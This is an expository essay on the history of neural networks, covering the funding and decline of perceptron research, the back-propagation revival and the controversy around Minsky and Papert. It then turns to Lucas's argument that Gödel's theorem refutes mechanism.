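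The second group, led by Rosen at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had built a learning machine called Minos. Nils Nilsson, a member of the group, wrote in a 1965 book that no efficient procedure was known for training all the layers of such a machine. The institute was still looking for a theory. In a proposal for another year of Air Force support (put online by SRI, 2021), it planned a "Calculus of Networks of Adaptive Elements", starting with the mathematical conditions under which a network can solve a classification problem at all. Supporters of neural networks evidently wanted the kind of theory that Minsky and Papert were developing, though they hoped for different results.

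By 1965 or 1966 the money for Minos was running out. Rosen's group spent three or four months looking for a new project and settled on a mobile robot, later named Shakey. It used a symbolic model of its surroundings to plan routes through rooms containing large blocks. To learn LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, the group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's. The National Academies Press's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* dates SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center to 1966, with Rosen in charge. Peter Hart, who joined that year, told Olazaran that the group's outlook was symbolic by then.

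Minsky had some influence on SRI's move away from perceptrons. He had consulted for SRI a couple of times, and Rosen remembered that he "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Rosen also said that it took a year and a half to two years to sell the robot to ARPA, partly because the group had to win over people who disliked perceptrons. But the SRI researchers mainly attributed the move to their own lack of progress and to the appeal of new work on machine vision, such as Larry Roberts's program at MIT, which turned photographs of blocks into line drawings and compared them with stored shapes.

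Rosenblatt, now at Cornell University, carried on. His programme had been studying what he called four-layer perceptrons, which have two layers of association units between the sensors and the output. Kesten (1963), in *A Note on Probabilistic Convergence in Adaptive Four-Layer Perceptrons*, analysed mathematically how they learn. Rosenblatt's last perceptron project was Tobermory, named after the talking cat in a short story by Saki. He wanted the machine to see a mouse, hear it squeak and say aloud that it was a mouse.

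He also injected rats with brain extracts from trained rats to see whether learned behaviour would transfer, and worked on a method for detecting planets around other stars. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) write in *perceptron*, a book about his life and work, that by 1971 his peers thought nearly all of his projects had failed.

### What is known about Rosenblatt's funding

Most of the evidence about Rosenblatt's funding comes from conflicting recollections. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, told Olazaran that in the 1960s the office had $40,000 to $50,000, apparently for a single project. ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book came out, and said that Rosenblatt had no success with ARPA or the National Science Foundation. Yovits likewise said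 that ONR rarely supported big projects. He doubted that a larger perceptron would have been worth building with the technology of the time.

Project MAC, an MIT project on shared computers, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, according to National Academies Press. That is about $770,000 a year, or at least 15 times Denicoff's figure for ONR.

Denicoff's explanation was that Rosenblatt did not offer a large practical benefit. This can be only part of the answer, because ARPA did not demand much practical benefit from MIT either. The AI money in Project MAC came with few specific objectives, and leading symbolic researchers could work more or less without regard to immediate applications. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, justified AI as a route to better military command systems, but that was a long-term hope, and Rosenblatt could have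 made a similar promise about reading aerial photographs. More likely, ARPA's managers trusted the researchers they had chosen and expected more from the symbolic approach.

Richard O'Brien, the head of biological sciences at Cornell, remembered much larger grants. At a memorial for Rosenblatt in July 1971, he said that only a few years earlier Rosenblatt had received "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year". O'Brien called Rosenblatt "a victim of the Mansfield amendment" and said the money had "melted like summer snow". This amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 required military agencies to support only research directly relevant to a military need.

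The two accounts may cover different funding, since O'Brien spoke of "agencies" in the plural and his total could include the work on rats and astronomy as well as perceptrons. Rosenblatt also thanked an Air Force centre for help with the Mark 1 and the Atomic Energy Commission for access to computers, so ONR was not his only source of help. O'Brien spoke much closer to the events, but at a memorial, while Denicoff, who knew the military budgets from the inside, was remembering them about twenty years later. Only the grant records could settle the amounts.

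The Mansfield Amendment passed at most about two years before Rosenblatt died. It may well have cost him much of his remaining funding, but it came too late to explain why he failed to get a large grant in the mid-1960s, or to have driven Widrow or the SRI group out of the field.

Olazaran also points to a general slowdown in American science spending, which had grown very fast after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The growth rate fell from about 1965, and the agencies began to ask for more direct returns. This probably hurt Rosenblatt, whose work was hard to present as an application. Yet in the same year ARPA increased its support for AI at Stanford University, and it soon began funding SRI's robot, so money for AI was still growing, at least for a while, at the places ARPA favoured.

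Yovits also mentioned that Rosenblatt had taken part in a peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance. ONR managed to work with him anyway, and there is no evidence that shows whether this counted against him at ARPA.

### The replies to the book

Block's 1970 review was the closest thing to an official reply from Rosenblatt's side. Block objected that the book covered only a narrow class of machines, and argued that Minsky and Papert misunderstood why researchers had studied that class. In his account, researchers had regarded the simple perceptron as a "temporary handhold". They found its learning theorem encouraging because it showed that even the simplest networks could improve with training, which suggested that more complicated ones might do something interesting. Block cited a series of papers on networks with more layers and with feedback, and concluded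 that the capabilities of perceptrons were "still mostly unexplored".

Block also questioned the choice of tasks. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd or an even number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, one connected and one not, and Block thought it virtually impossible to tell by eye which was which. Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, so he had no reason to mind if his machine failed at tasks that people also fail.

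This is a good reason not to treat parity as a test of intelligence, but a weaker one for connectedness. People struggle with the patterns on the cover, but they easily see whether simple figures, such as those in the book's proof about diameter-limited perceptrons, are in one piece. They can also trace a confusing pattern with a finger until they find the answer, whereas a simple perceptron has no second step. Rosenblatt had also listed the separation of figure from background among his most serious unsolved problems.

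Widrow's objection was similar to Block's first one. He told Olazaran that the book contained good mathematics, but that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that their results were "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks he had been studying. He was right about the scope of the theorems, but he had been unable to train those networks. Minsky and Papert had also judged, without proof, that the extension to many layers was "sterile". Neither Widrow nor Block had a working method with which to answer them, and Block could reply only that the question was open.

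The question remained open for lack of people to work on it. Olazaran found almost nothing about Rosenblatt's personal reaction to the book. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in Chesapeake Bay on 11 July 1971, his 43rd birthday. Widrow was busy with signal processing and the SRI group was busy with its robot, so none of the three groups that had led the field was left to continue Block's argument.

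### Weighing the causes

The lack of a training method for multilayer networks is the best-supported cause of the decline. Hawkins wrote about it in 1961, Rosenblatt in 1962 and Nilsson in 1965, so the evidence does not depend on later memories. The lack of a method also explains the timing, since Widrow and the SRI group left after several years of failed attempts, and both found other work that was going better.

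Weak hardware slowed the attempts. The SRI group had no computer for simulations until 1964, and Yovits thought that what Rosenblatt wanted could not yet be built. But Widrow failed even with small networks. Better computers would have let him test more procedures, but he would still have had to work out which ones to test. Access to computers also depended partly on funding, because ARPA concentrated the best machines in the few centres it supported.

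ARPA's choice of symbolic AI was probably the next most important factor. Its computing office opened in 1962, and Olazaran cites an estimate that the agency provided about 75% of American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964. This gave researchers a strong incentive to change fields and made it very hard for groups outside the favoured centres to compete. But ARPA's choice was connected to the technical problem. Symbolic programs were proving theorems and playing checkers when neural networks had stopped improving, and that alone would have given a funder some reason to prefer symbolic AI.

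The book came too late to cause most of the decline. Without it, Widrow would still have been working on antennas in 1969, and Rosenblatt would still have been short of money. It may have mattered more in the following decade, by discouraging people from entering the field. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks as a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, recalled "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert. Minsky suggested in 1981 that the book had instead been "too good", because it settled all the easy conjectures and left students with nothing to prove. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from people with a stake in the matter, and neither establishes how many students stayed away.

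### Olazaran's account of the official history

Olazaran's own explanation gives more weight to power and institutions. He starts from the idea in the sociology of science that researchers can in principle interpret any result in more than one way and continue a dispute indefinitely. In practice, disputes end when one side has gathered so much support, money and equipment that the other can no longer compete. Sociologists call this closure. Minsky and Papert's supporters had ARPA's backing, the digital computer and a growing list of successful programs, while Rosenblatt's supporters had promises about future networks.

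On this account, the belief that the book had shown neural networks to be a dead end resulted from the controversy ending and did not cause it to end. In a later article in *Social Studies of Science*, Olazaran calls this belief the "official history" of the debate and argues that it helped make symbolic AI look legitimate. Triple Ampersand (2020) credits Olazaran and the sociologist Trevor Pinch with distinguishing an "official-history mode" of describing a controversy from a "research-area mode". In the official-history mode, the theorems had refuted neural networks, whereas in the research-area mode, specialists knew that the theorems concerned single-layer machines and disagreed about what followed for other machines.

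Other evidence fits this view. In 1963 *Computers and Thought*, the most important early collection of AI papers, left out neural networks because its editors considered progress there "barely discernible". Pamela McCorduck's influential 1979 history of AI gave Rosenblatt about two pages. Dobson and Mosteirin criticise it for adopting the attitudes of the symbolic researchers, one of whom had described Rosenblatt to McCorduck as a "press agent's dream".

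One weakness of Olazaran's method is that he refuses on principle to explain the outcome by one side's technical superiority, because the two sides were disputing exactly that. But in 1966 nobody in these groups had a general method for training a multilayer network. That was true however anyone interpreted the results, and several of the people he interviewed gave it as a reason for leaving. His thesis therefore explains what people believed afterwards more convincingly than why the research stopped. Going from theorems about one layer to a verdict on all neural networks required a further premise, and the success of symbolic AI made people less inclined to examine it.

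His interviews are most useful for explaining why people left. He did them in the United States in the autumn of 1989, when neural networks were popular again and former researchers could easily have blamed Minsky for everything. Rosen did complain about him, but Rosen, Nilsson and Widrow all admitted that they had failed to solve the training problem, which makes their accounts more credible.

The interviews are less reliable on dates and numbers. Widrow thought that Hoff had left for the chip company Intel in 1965 or 1966, but Intel did not exist until 1968. Minsky spoke of "maybe thousands of projects" on neural networks in the early 1960s, but his own book had estimated perhaps a hundred groups. Rosenblatt and Block had died, and Olazaran could not establish exactly when Rosenblatt's support had ended. Interviews with people who worked on neural networks also can't show how many others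 decided not to.

In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, proposed that a system for manipulating symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. As part of their evidence, they cited "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how people or machines might produce intelligent behaviour. This absence was weak evidence that no alternative was possible, because few well-funded researchers had looked for one. ARPA had supported symbolic AI for more than a decade, and only a few isolated researchers were still working on neural networks.

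## How the verdict on neural networks was reversed

Widrow, the SRI group and Rosenblatt had not found a practical way to train hidden units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) described one, back-propagation, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. They noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found similar procedures. The Office of Naval Research, which had paid for Rosenblatt's perceptron, helped fund their work. Their report became a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), the book that did most to revive neural network research, which was now called connectionism.

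### One step of back-propagation

Back-propagation starts from a measure of error, which for a single output is half the squared difference between the target *t* and the actual output *o*. It calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, a method called gradient descent. Gradient descent doesn't work with threshold units, because a slight change in a weight usually doesn't change their output. Rumelhart and his colleagues therefore used units with a smooth output, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is the weighted total of the inputs plus a bias (a threshold with its sign reversed). The slope of this function is *y*(1 − *y*), where *y* is the unit's output.

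In this example, an exclusive-or network has one hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output. The inputs are *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, so the target is 1. With the invented starting weights in the table below, the hidden unit's total is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and its output is 0.5. The output unit's total is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so its output is also 0.5, which is too low.

The output unit's error signal is the shortfall times the slope, (1 − 0.5) × 0.25 = 0.125. The hidden unit has no target, so its error signal is calculated from its effect on the output unit. The connecting weight is 0.6, so a small rise in the hidden unit's output raises the output unit's total by 0.6 times as much. The hidden unit's error signal is therefore 0.125 × 0.6 × 0.25, or about 0.019. Each weight then changes by the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the input on that connection, times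 a learning rate, here 0.5.

| Weight | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ to hidden unit | 0.4 | +0.009 | 0.409 |
| *x*₂ to hidden unit | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Bias of hidden unit | −0.4 | +0.009 | −0.391 |
| *x*₁ to output unit | 0.2 | +0.063 | 0.263 |
| *x*₂ to output unit | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Hidden unit to output unit | 0.6 | +0.031 | 0.631 |
| Bias of output unit | −0.5 | +0.063 | −0.437 |

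With the new weights, the same input produces an output of about 0.536. In a larger network, a hidden unit's error signal is the sum of the contributions from all the units it feeds, and the calculation runs backwards one layer at a time. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward one. Without hidden units, the method reduces to a version of the rule Widrow and Hoff devised in 1959.

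### What the networks learned

Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times. In one run, which took 558 sweeps through the four input patterns, the hidden unit learned to turn on only when both inputs were off, roughly the reverse of the textbook solution.

Two of the runs failed. Both used two hidden units and no direct connections, and both ended in the same local minimum, a setting of the weights from which every small change increases the error, even though a better setting exists elsewhere. After 6,587 presentations of each pattern, the network still gave an output of 0.5 for two of the four patterns. A larger learning rate allowed it to escape. Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, also found that adding hidden units reduced the average number of presentations needed for learning, from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32.

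The group also used back-propagation to train networks on parity, with between two and eight inputs. The hidden units learned from examples to count the active inputs, in essentially the design that Minsky and Papert had worked out by hand for the Gamba machine.

Learning parity was slow, however. The published solution for four inputs took 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns, or 45,200 presentations in all, compared with 2,232 for the exclusive-or run. That is about twenty times as many presentations for twice as many inputs. These are single runs on different networks, so they don't establish a rate of growth, but they give little reason to expect large parity problems to be easy. Training also covered every possible pattern, so the network could succeed without generalising.

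Other experiments did test generalisation. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), published in *Nature*, describes a network that learned facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to name the relative. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 facts, it also answered the remaining four correctly. Nothing in the input marked nationality, generation or branch of the family, but some hidden units came to represent each of these. A perceptron with fixed features cannot learn such representations, because its designer has to supply the useful features in advance.

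### What back-propagation answered

The 1985 report ends by quoting Minsky and Papert's judgement that the extension to many layers was "sterile". Rumelhart and colleagues believed they had answered the challenge and shown that this pessimism was misplaced. They admitted that their method was not guaranteed to find a solution to every solvable problem, but said that in practice it found one in virtually every case.

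The answer came from experiment. Minsky and Papert had imagined that somebody might discover "some powerful convergence theorem" for multilayer machines, but back-propagation came with no such theorem. The perceptron procedure always finds suitable weights if they exist, whereas back-propagation may stop at a local minimum. Back-propagation turned out to be very useful without a guarantee, a possibility that Minsky and Papert had given little attention in 1969.

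The theorems were unaffected, because they do not cover networks that learn their hidden features. Rumelhart and his colleagues understood this. They praised the "very careful analysis" in *Perceptrons* and credited Minsky and Papert with pointing out that a large enough hidden layer makes any mapping possible. In *Nature*, they described a network that had to detect whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical about its centre, and they cited the book for the proof that this task requires intermediate units.

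The solution to the symmetry task needed only two hidden units. In each unit, the weights on mirror-image inputs were equal in size and opposite in sign, so symmetrical patterns cancelled out. The weights on each side of the centre were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives every combination of three inputs a different total, so no asymmetrical pattern could cancel out. Training produced these weights after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns.

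### Minsky and Papert's reply

Minsky and Papert published an expanded edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988, with a new chapter on the revival. In a passage that Olazaran quotes, they denied that there had been a connectionist revolution, because they saw "little clear-cut change in the conceptual basis of the field".

Minsky and Papert's main objection was that no theoretical analysis showed that the new networks, which had solved toy problems, would keep working on problems of realistic size. They had made a similar complaint in 1969, when they saw no good in experiments that ignored the "limiting factors" bound to appear once a small model grew to a useful size. They also objected that back-propagation, like any form of hill climbing, can get stuck.

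Both objections had some basis. The exclusive-or experiments had produced a local minimum, and mathematicians soon found false minima even in networks of smooth units with no hidden layer. A theorem also showed that deciding whether a network of just three threshold units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, so no efficient method can handle every case unless a very large class of apparently hard problems is easy. But the theorem applies only to methods that must succeed on every possible set of examples, including sets constructed to be difficult, where success means a perfect fit.

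Papert (1988) gave a more personal account in *One AI or Many?*, retelling the history as a version of Snow White. Symbolic AI and neural networks are sisters competing for the money of "Lord DARPA" (ARPA under its later name). The jealous sister sends Minsky and Papert, the huntsmen, to kill the other, but they bring back a pig's heart. In other words, people read their book as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had demonstrated "something much less than this". Papert wrote that the book was also misleading because it suggested that one-layer perceptrons were the core of connectionism.

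It is unclear how much of this is a confession. Papert introduces the story as the standard version of connectionist history, so he may only be reporting the charge of misleading readers. Speaking for himself, he admits to "some hostility in the energy behind the research" and to annoyance that money and effort were going into neural networks. But he says that most of the motivation was to understand which tasks suit which machines. By his count, more than half of the book concerned surprising things that perceptrons can do. He blamed the misreading on a habit in AI of looking for one mechanism that explains all intelligence. People with this habit would naturally take a theorem about what one machine can't do as a verdict on a whole approach.

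Papert applied the same reasoning to the exclusive-or experiment. He wanted a theory that would explain why the network needed 2,232 presentations to learn this task and predict which tasks would need more. He thought that admiring the network for learning at all and dismissing it for needing so many presentations both missed the point. Learning to accept only the input 1, 0 or only 0, 1 is easy, but learning both in the same network is harder. Some theorems in *Perceptrons* prove that the added difficulty of combining two tasks can be arbitrarily large, and Papert thought researchers should assume that new networks might have the same problem until somebody proved otherwise.

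He also denied that better computers explained the revival, saying that the influential demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He preferred a cultural explanation, that people had become more attracted to holistic ways of thinking. But if the computers of 1970 were adequate, researchers then probably lacked the training method. This explanation is simpler, and it fits the evidence about why Widrow and the SRI group gave up.

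### How the forecast fared

The warning about scale was reasonable in 1988 but wrong as a forecast about neural networks in general. The exclusive-or network with one hidden unit had seven adjustable numbers, counting biases. AlexNet, which had about 60 million, won a major image recognition competition by a wide margin in 2012 after training on 1.2 million photographs. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion. AlexNet and GPT-3 both learned by gradient descent with back-propagation. Performance did not collapse as networks grew, and larger networks with more data have usually done better.

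Local minima also proved less of an obstacle than Minsky and Papert expected. Rumelhart and colleagues had found poor local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. They suggested that each extra connection adds a dimension to the space of possible weights, and that these dimensions provide ways around barriers. The problem would then become less serious as networks grew, whereas critics had feared it would become worse. Later experience has largely supported this view, although training can still fail in other ways.

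Minsky and Papert were right that nobody had a theory to justify confidence in 1988. Researchers discovered mostly by trying it that the method scales, and no general theorem yet predicts which tasks a large network will learn. Success also took more than enlarging the networks of 1986. AlexNet, for example, applied the same small, learned features at every position in the image, which suits pictures. Minsky and Papert had argued in 1969 that learning at a useful speed needs suitable structure at the start, and that argument has held up better than their pessimism about multilayer learning.

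In *Foreword* (2017), his introduction to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, the machine learning researcher Léon Bottou reached a sympathetic conclusion about the book. He had first read it in the late 1980s as the book that had supposedly ended research on its subject. While writing the foreword, he decided it was more useful to ask what Minsky and Papert had understood that neural network research lacked in the 1960s and 1980s, and probably still lacks. He thought that asking whether the book had ended the research was the wrong question.

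### The exclusive-or legend

In the popular version of the story, Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can't do exclusive-or, and neural network research stopped. University course notes called *The XOR Problem* give a typical example in a warning box, which says that the impossibility of exclusive-or "killed perceptron research and triggered the first AI Winter". A later chapter of the same course, *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, is more careful and separates what the book proved from the false conclusions that people drew.

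Exclusive-or was a minor part of the book's argument, and Hawkins had already published the example in 1961. The book's parity theorem mattered because the required feature grows with the retina, and exclusive-or, which is parity on two points, does not show this growth.

The revival probably did much to make exclusive-or famous. Rumelhart and colleagues opened their report with it as the "classic example" of a task that needs hidden units, and made it the first task in their results. Other researchers then used it to test their own training methods. *XOR*, a benchmark description maintained by Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon University, calls the task the most popular learning benchmark in the then-recent literature and credits Minsky and Papert with pointing out its special role.

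Exclusive-or is convenient for teaching. A single threshold unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two inputs, and the exceptions are exclusive-or and its opposite. A teacher can draw the four input patterns as the corners of a square and show that no straight line separates the corners where the answer is yes from those where it is no. The proof about parity, by comparison, takes a page of algebra, and the one about connectedness takes longer.

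The short version easily leads to a second misreading, that back-propagation refuted the book. If the book's main result were that neural networks can't do exclusive-or, a network that learns exclusive-or would look like a counterexample. Minsky objected to this misreading in a later online comment, replying to an author who he thought had not read the book. He pointed out that almost all of the book is about whether suitable weights exist, not how to find them.

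Minsky was right about the theorems, but in the same comment he made new claims that go well beyond them. He wrote that extra layers let a network recognise more patterns, but only with exponentially more resources. He also thought it clear that a multilayer network without loops cannot recognise connectedness unless it has about as many layers as the retina has points, though he admitted he had no decent proof.

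Both claims are false for connectedness. On a retina of 10,000 points, the path-doubling network described earlier needs around 30 layers, not 10,000, and the number of units does not grow exponentially. An expert who had proved the theorems himself still had unreliable intuitions about machines they didn't cover. Papert had drawn much the same lesson from their work together. It sometimes took them years to prove a conjecture about perceptrons or discover that it was seriously flawed, and he wrote that this left him with deep respect for how hard it is to know what a machine can't do.

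### Parity and gradient training

Parity is still a hard case for neural networks, but the difficulty is now in learning it. A multilayer network can compute parity with one hidden unit per input, but gradient descent may not find the weights. For one version of the task, there is a precise result showing that it will not.

Suppose a network receives *n* random bits and must output the parity of *k* of them, without any information about which *k*. Let the correct answer χ(*x*) be +1 when the parity is even and −1 when it is odd. Let *f*(*x*) be the network's output and *g*(*x*) the rate at which that output changes with one of the weights. If the error is half the squared difference between *f*(*x*) and χ(*x*), its gradient with respect to that weight is the average of *f*(*x*)*g*(*x*) minus the average of χ(*x*)*g*(*x*). Only the second average depends on which bits matter, so all the gradient's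 information about them is in that average.

That average is nearly always tiny. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, which makes them orthogonal. As a result, the squares of the second average, added up over all *C* possible sets of *k* bits, total at most the average of *g*². For a typical set, the square is therefore at most 1/*C* of the average of *g*².

For *n* = 8 and *k* = 4 there are only 70 possible sets, and the signal is easy to detect. For *n* = 100 and *k* = 50 there are about 10^29. Estimating the gradient from *N* examples leaves a random error whose square is about 1/*N* of the average of *g*², so the signal would be lost in the noise until *N* approached 10^29. Adding layers would not solve the problem, because the argument does not depend on the network's design. Minsky and Papert warned about this kind of failure, in which a method succeeds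 in a small demonstration but is hopeless at a larger size.

The result applies to training that relies on averaged gradients of limited precision, and to a typical choice of the hidden bits. A network can do better if its initial features happen to suit those bits, and other methods can also do better. Each example provides one equation about which bits matter, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and ordinary elimination can usually solve the equations with slightly more than 100 error-free examples.

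Intermediate steps can remove the obstacle. The transformer, the type of network behind current language models, produces its output one piece at a time and can use its earlier output as input. Suppose the training examples include the running parity after each of the 50 relevant bits, as well as the final answer. Each running parity is the exclusive-or of the previous one and a single new bit. Even at the last step, the network has to find the right pair among only 149 earlier values (the 100 input bits and 49 running parities), which gives 11,026 possible pairs.

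Gradient training can detect a signal of that size with a practical number of examples, and each step is then a two-input task like the one networks learned in 1985. A transformer trained only on the final answers still faces the 10^29 possibilities. If it is also trained on the running parities, it can learn to work like the simple serial program for parity described earlier.

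## Lucas's argument that Gödel's theorem refutes mechanism

The perceptron theorems covered too narrow a class of machines to support the conclusion many readers drew from them. Gödel's theorems apply more widely, to every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and so to every program that proves theorems in such a system. The doubtful premises in the argument against mechanism are about the human mind. Mechanism, in this debate, is the thesis that a machine could produce whatever a human mind can, here in mathematics. Lucas made the best-known attempt to refute it with Gödel's theorems, but Gödel had reached a more cautious conclusion ten years earlier.

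### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel presented his conclusion in a lecture at Brown University on 26 December 1951. He distinguished objective mathematics, which is all mathematical truths, from subjective mathematics, which is everything the human mind can prove by any means it could conceive. The incompleteness theorems imply that no sound formal system can prove all of objective mathematics, but their implications for subjective mathematics are less obvious.

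*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* reconstructs Gödel's reasoning. Gödel imagined someone who sets out a formal system, claims to see with certainty that its axioms and rules are correct, and believes that they contain all of mathematics. This person contradicts himself, because anyone who sees that a system is correct also sees that it is consistent. He therefore knows a mathematical fact, the system's consistency, that the system cannot prove by the second incompleteness theorem.

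This refutes only someone who claims to know that the system is correct. Gödel allowed that a machine might produce exactly what the human mind can prove, provided nobody could know with mathematical certainty that all its output was correct. The mind would then be a machine that could not fully understand its own workings. The machine's Gödel sentence would be true, but no human could prove it.

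Gödel concluded that at least one of two claims must be true, and both may be. The first is that the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine". The second is that there are mathematical problems no human proof can settle, such as whether certain equations have solutions in whole numbers. Philosophers call this conclusion Gödel's disjunction, and he described it as a "mathematically established fact".

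He thought that each claim counted against materialism. The brain appears to be a finite machine made of neurons, so a mind that surpasses every such machine must be more than a working brain. He also argued that if some truths are beyond human proof, then people did not create mathematics, because a creator knows all the properties of his creations. The second argument is weak, since the inventors of chess did not know whether White can always force a win.

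Gödel himself was convinced that the mind surpasses every machine and that human reason can settle every mathematical question, but he did not claim to have proved either. He thought that a proof would require a better understanding of concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth, which gives rise to paradoxes like "this sentence is false". He told the logician Hao Wang that if somebody resolved these paradoxes, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine". The lecture first appeared in print in 1995, so Lucas and his early critics argued without it.

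### Turing's reply and Putnam's

The idea that Gödel's theorem shows people can outdo machines was older than the lecture. In 1941 the logician Emil Post wrote that once somebody builds a machine for proving theorems, "we could prove a theorem it does not prove". Krajewski (2020) points out in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* that Post then reconsidered and decided this shows only that man cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking he can, not that man is not a machine.

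Turing (1950) discussed the idea as the "mathematical objection" to thinking machines. He used his own 1936 theorem instead of Gödel's because it applies directly to machines. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions. An interrogator describes a second machine, related to the first in a certain fairly simple way, and asks whether the second machine will ever answer "yes" to anything. The first machine will give a wrong answer or none, however long it has.

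Turing replied that people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He conceded that catching a machine in an error gives a genuine feeling of superiority, but thought this unimportant, because people often give wrong answers too and a person who catches out one machine has not beaten all machines at once. He added that there might be people cleverer than any given machine, and then other machines cleverer than those people.

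The philosopher Ernest Nagel and the mathematician James Newman popularized the argument in a 1956 article and then in their book *Gödel's Proof*. They judged the mind to be "far more complex and subtle than any non-living machine yet envisaged", which did not rule out machines of some unknown kind. In 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam called their argument "a misapplication of Gödel's theorem, pure and simple".

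Raatikainen, in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, traces the standard objection back to Putnam. Let T be a machine and U its Gödel sentence. A person can prove that if T is consistent, then U is true, but T can prove this too. T cannot prove U, and neither can the person without first establishing that T is consistent, which may be very difficult if T is complicated.

Nagel and Newman replied that Putnam had "dogmatically" assumed that the machine could construct any consistency proof a person could. Putnam's objection does not need that assumption, because the argument against mechanism depends on people always being able to find a consistency proof, which nobody had shown.

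### The argument of 1961

John Lucas (1929–2020), of Merton College, Oxford, read his paper to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959. His larger aim was to defend free will. In the memoir *John Lucas*, Swinburne describes him as well known for basing his advocacy of human freedom on Gödel's theorem. If people were machines, Lucas thought, science would require us to see them as determined automata. The argument in Lucas (1961), *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, has five steps:

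1. Every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system.
2. A machine that matched the human mind would be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, such a machine cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
4. A human mind can see that this sentence is true.
5. The mind is therefore not that machine, and the same argument applies to any other machine.

The first step relies on the correspondence between machines and formal systems. Lucas added that a randomising device makes no difference if it chooses only between permitted steps. Raatikainen objects that a Turing machine has no Gödel sentence of its own, because the same output corresponds to different theories under different codes. But fixing the code in advance easily solves this problem.

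Lucas's definition of a machine also limits his conclusion. Turing had suggested that machines above a certain complexity might start to have ideas of their own. Lucas accepted that this could happen, but he would no longer call the result a machine, because nobody could work out its behaviour from its parts. He would say its makers had created a mind, so he did not claim to have ruled out artificial minds altogether. But a computer program still corresponds to a formal system, however long and unpredictable it is, so complexity does not give it a way around Gödel's theorem.

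### The contest between mind and machine

Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which, he wrote, "the mind always has the last word" thanks to Gödel's theorem. The mechanist moves first by specifying a machine that is supposed to be equivalent to the mind. Lucas replies with the machine's Gödel sentence. The mechanist can add this sentence as an axiom, but the result is a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. The mechanist can even add a rule that generates an endless series of Gödel sentences. The rule is finite, so the enlarged machine still corresponds to a formal system, and it has a Gödel sentence outside the series.

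Lucas answered Turing that he did not need to defeat all machines at once, because a mechanist who says that the mind is a machine must mean one particular machine. He also did not need to show that minds are superior, because one difference, however trivial, is enough to show that a mind and a machine are not the same.

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, doubted that a mind could continue the game indefinitely. Counting its stages requires a new number after the whole series 1, 2, 3 and so on, then another after that, without end. These numbers are called transfinite ordinals, and a theorem by Church and Stephen Kleene shows that no program can generate names for all the ones that matter here. Hofstadter suggested that a mind might also run out of ways to continue. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect first read at a conference in 1990, Lucas (2003) replied that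 this assumes minds have the limits of machines. He added that, in any case, only the mechanist has to invent new names, while the mind just goes on to the next step.

The next step is easy if the mechanist shows how he built the new machine from one known to be sound. He might instead hand over a long table of instructions without saying where it came from. Lucas could still write down the machine's Gödel sentence by a routine procedure, but he could not tell whether the sentence was true unless he knew that the machine was consistent.

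### How the mind could know that the machine is consistent

Lucas gave several answers to this problem in 1961. He pointed out that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a proof of the system's consistency within the system itself, and that a mind can still use informal arguments outside it. He also thought it reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency, partly because thought would otherwise be impossible and partly because people can decide not to tolerate contradictions.

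Raatikainen responds that Lucas's argument depends on whether a person can recognise the consistency of any system that a mechanist might specify. Informal arguments that give less than mathematical certainty are no threat to mechanism. If informal arguments do give mathematical certainty, and nobody could ever formalise them, Lucas is assuming something stronger than the conclusion he wants to prove.

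Textbooks make it look easy to see that a system is consistent because they usually start with Peano arithmetic, whose axioms are familiar and seem plainly true. There is some room for doubt about stronger systems such as second-order arithmetic, more about the usual axioms of set theory, and still more when set theorists add axioms asserting the existence of enormous infinite sets. For some of these added axioms, the only evidence of consistency may be that they seem to formalise a coherent idea and that nobody has yet derived a contradiction.

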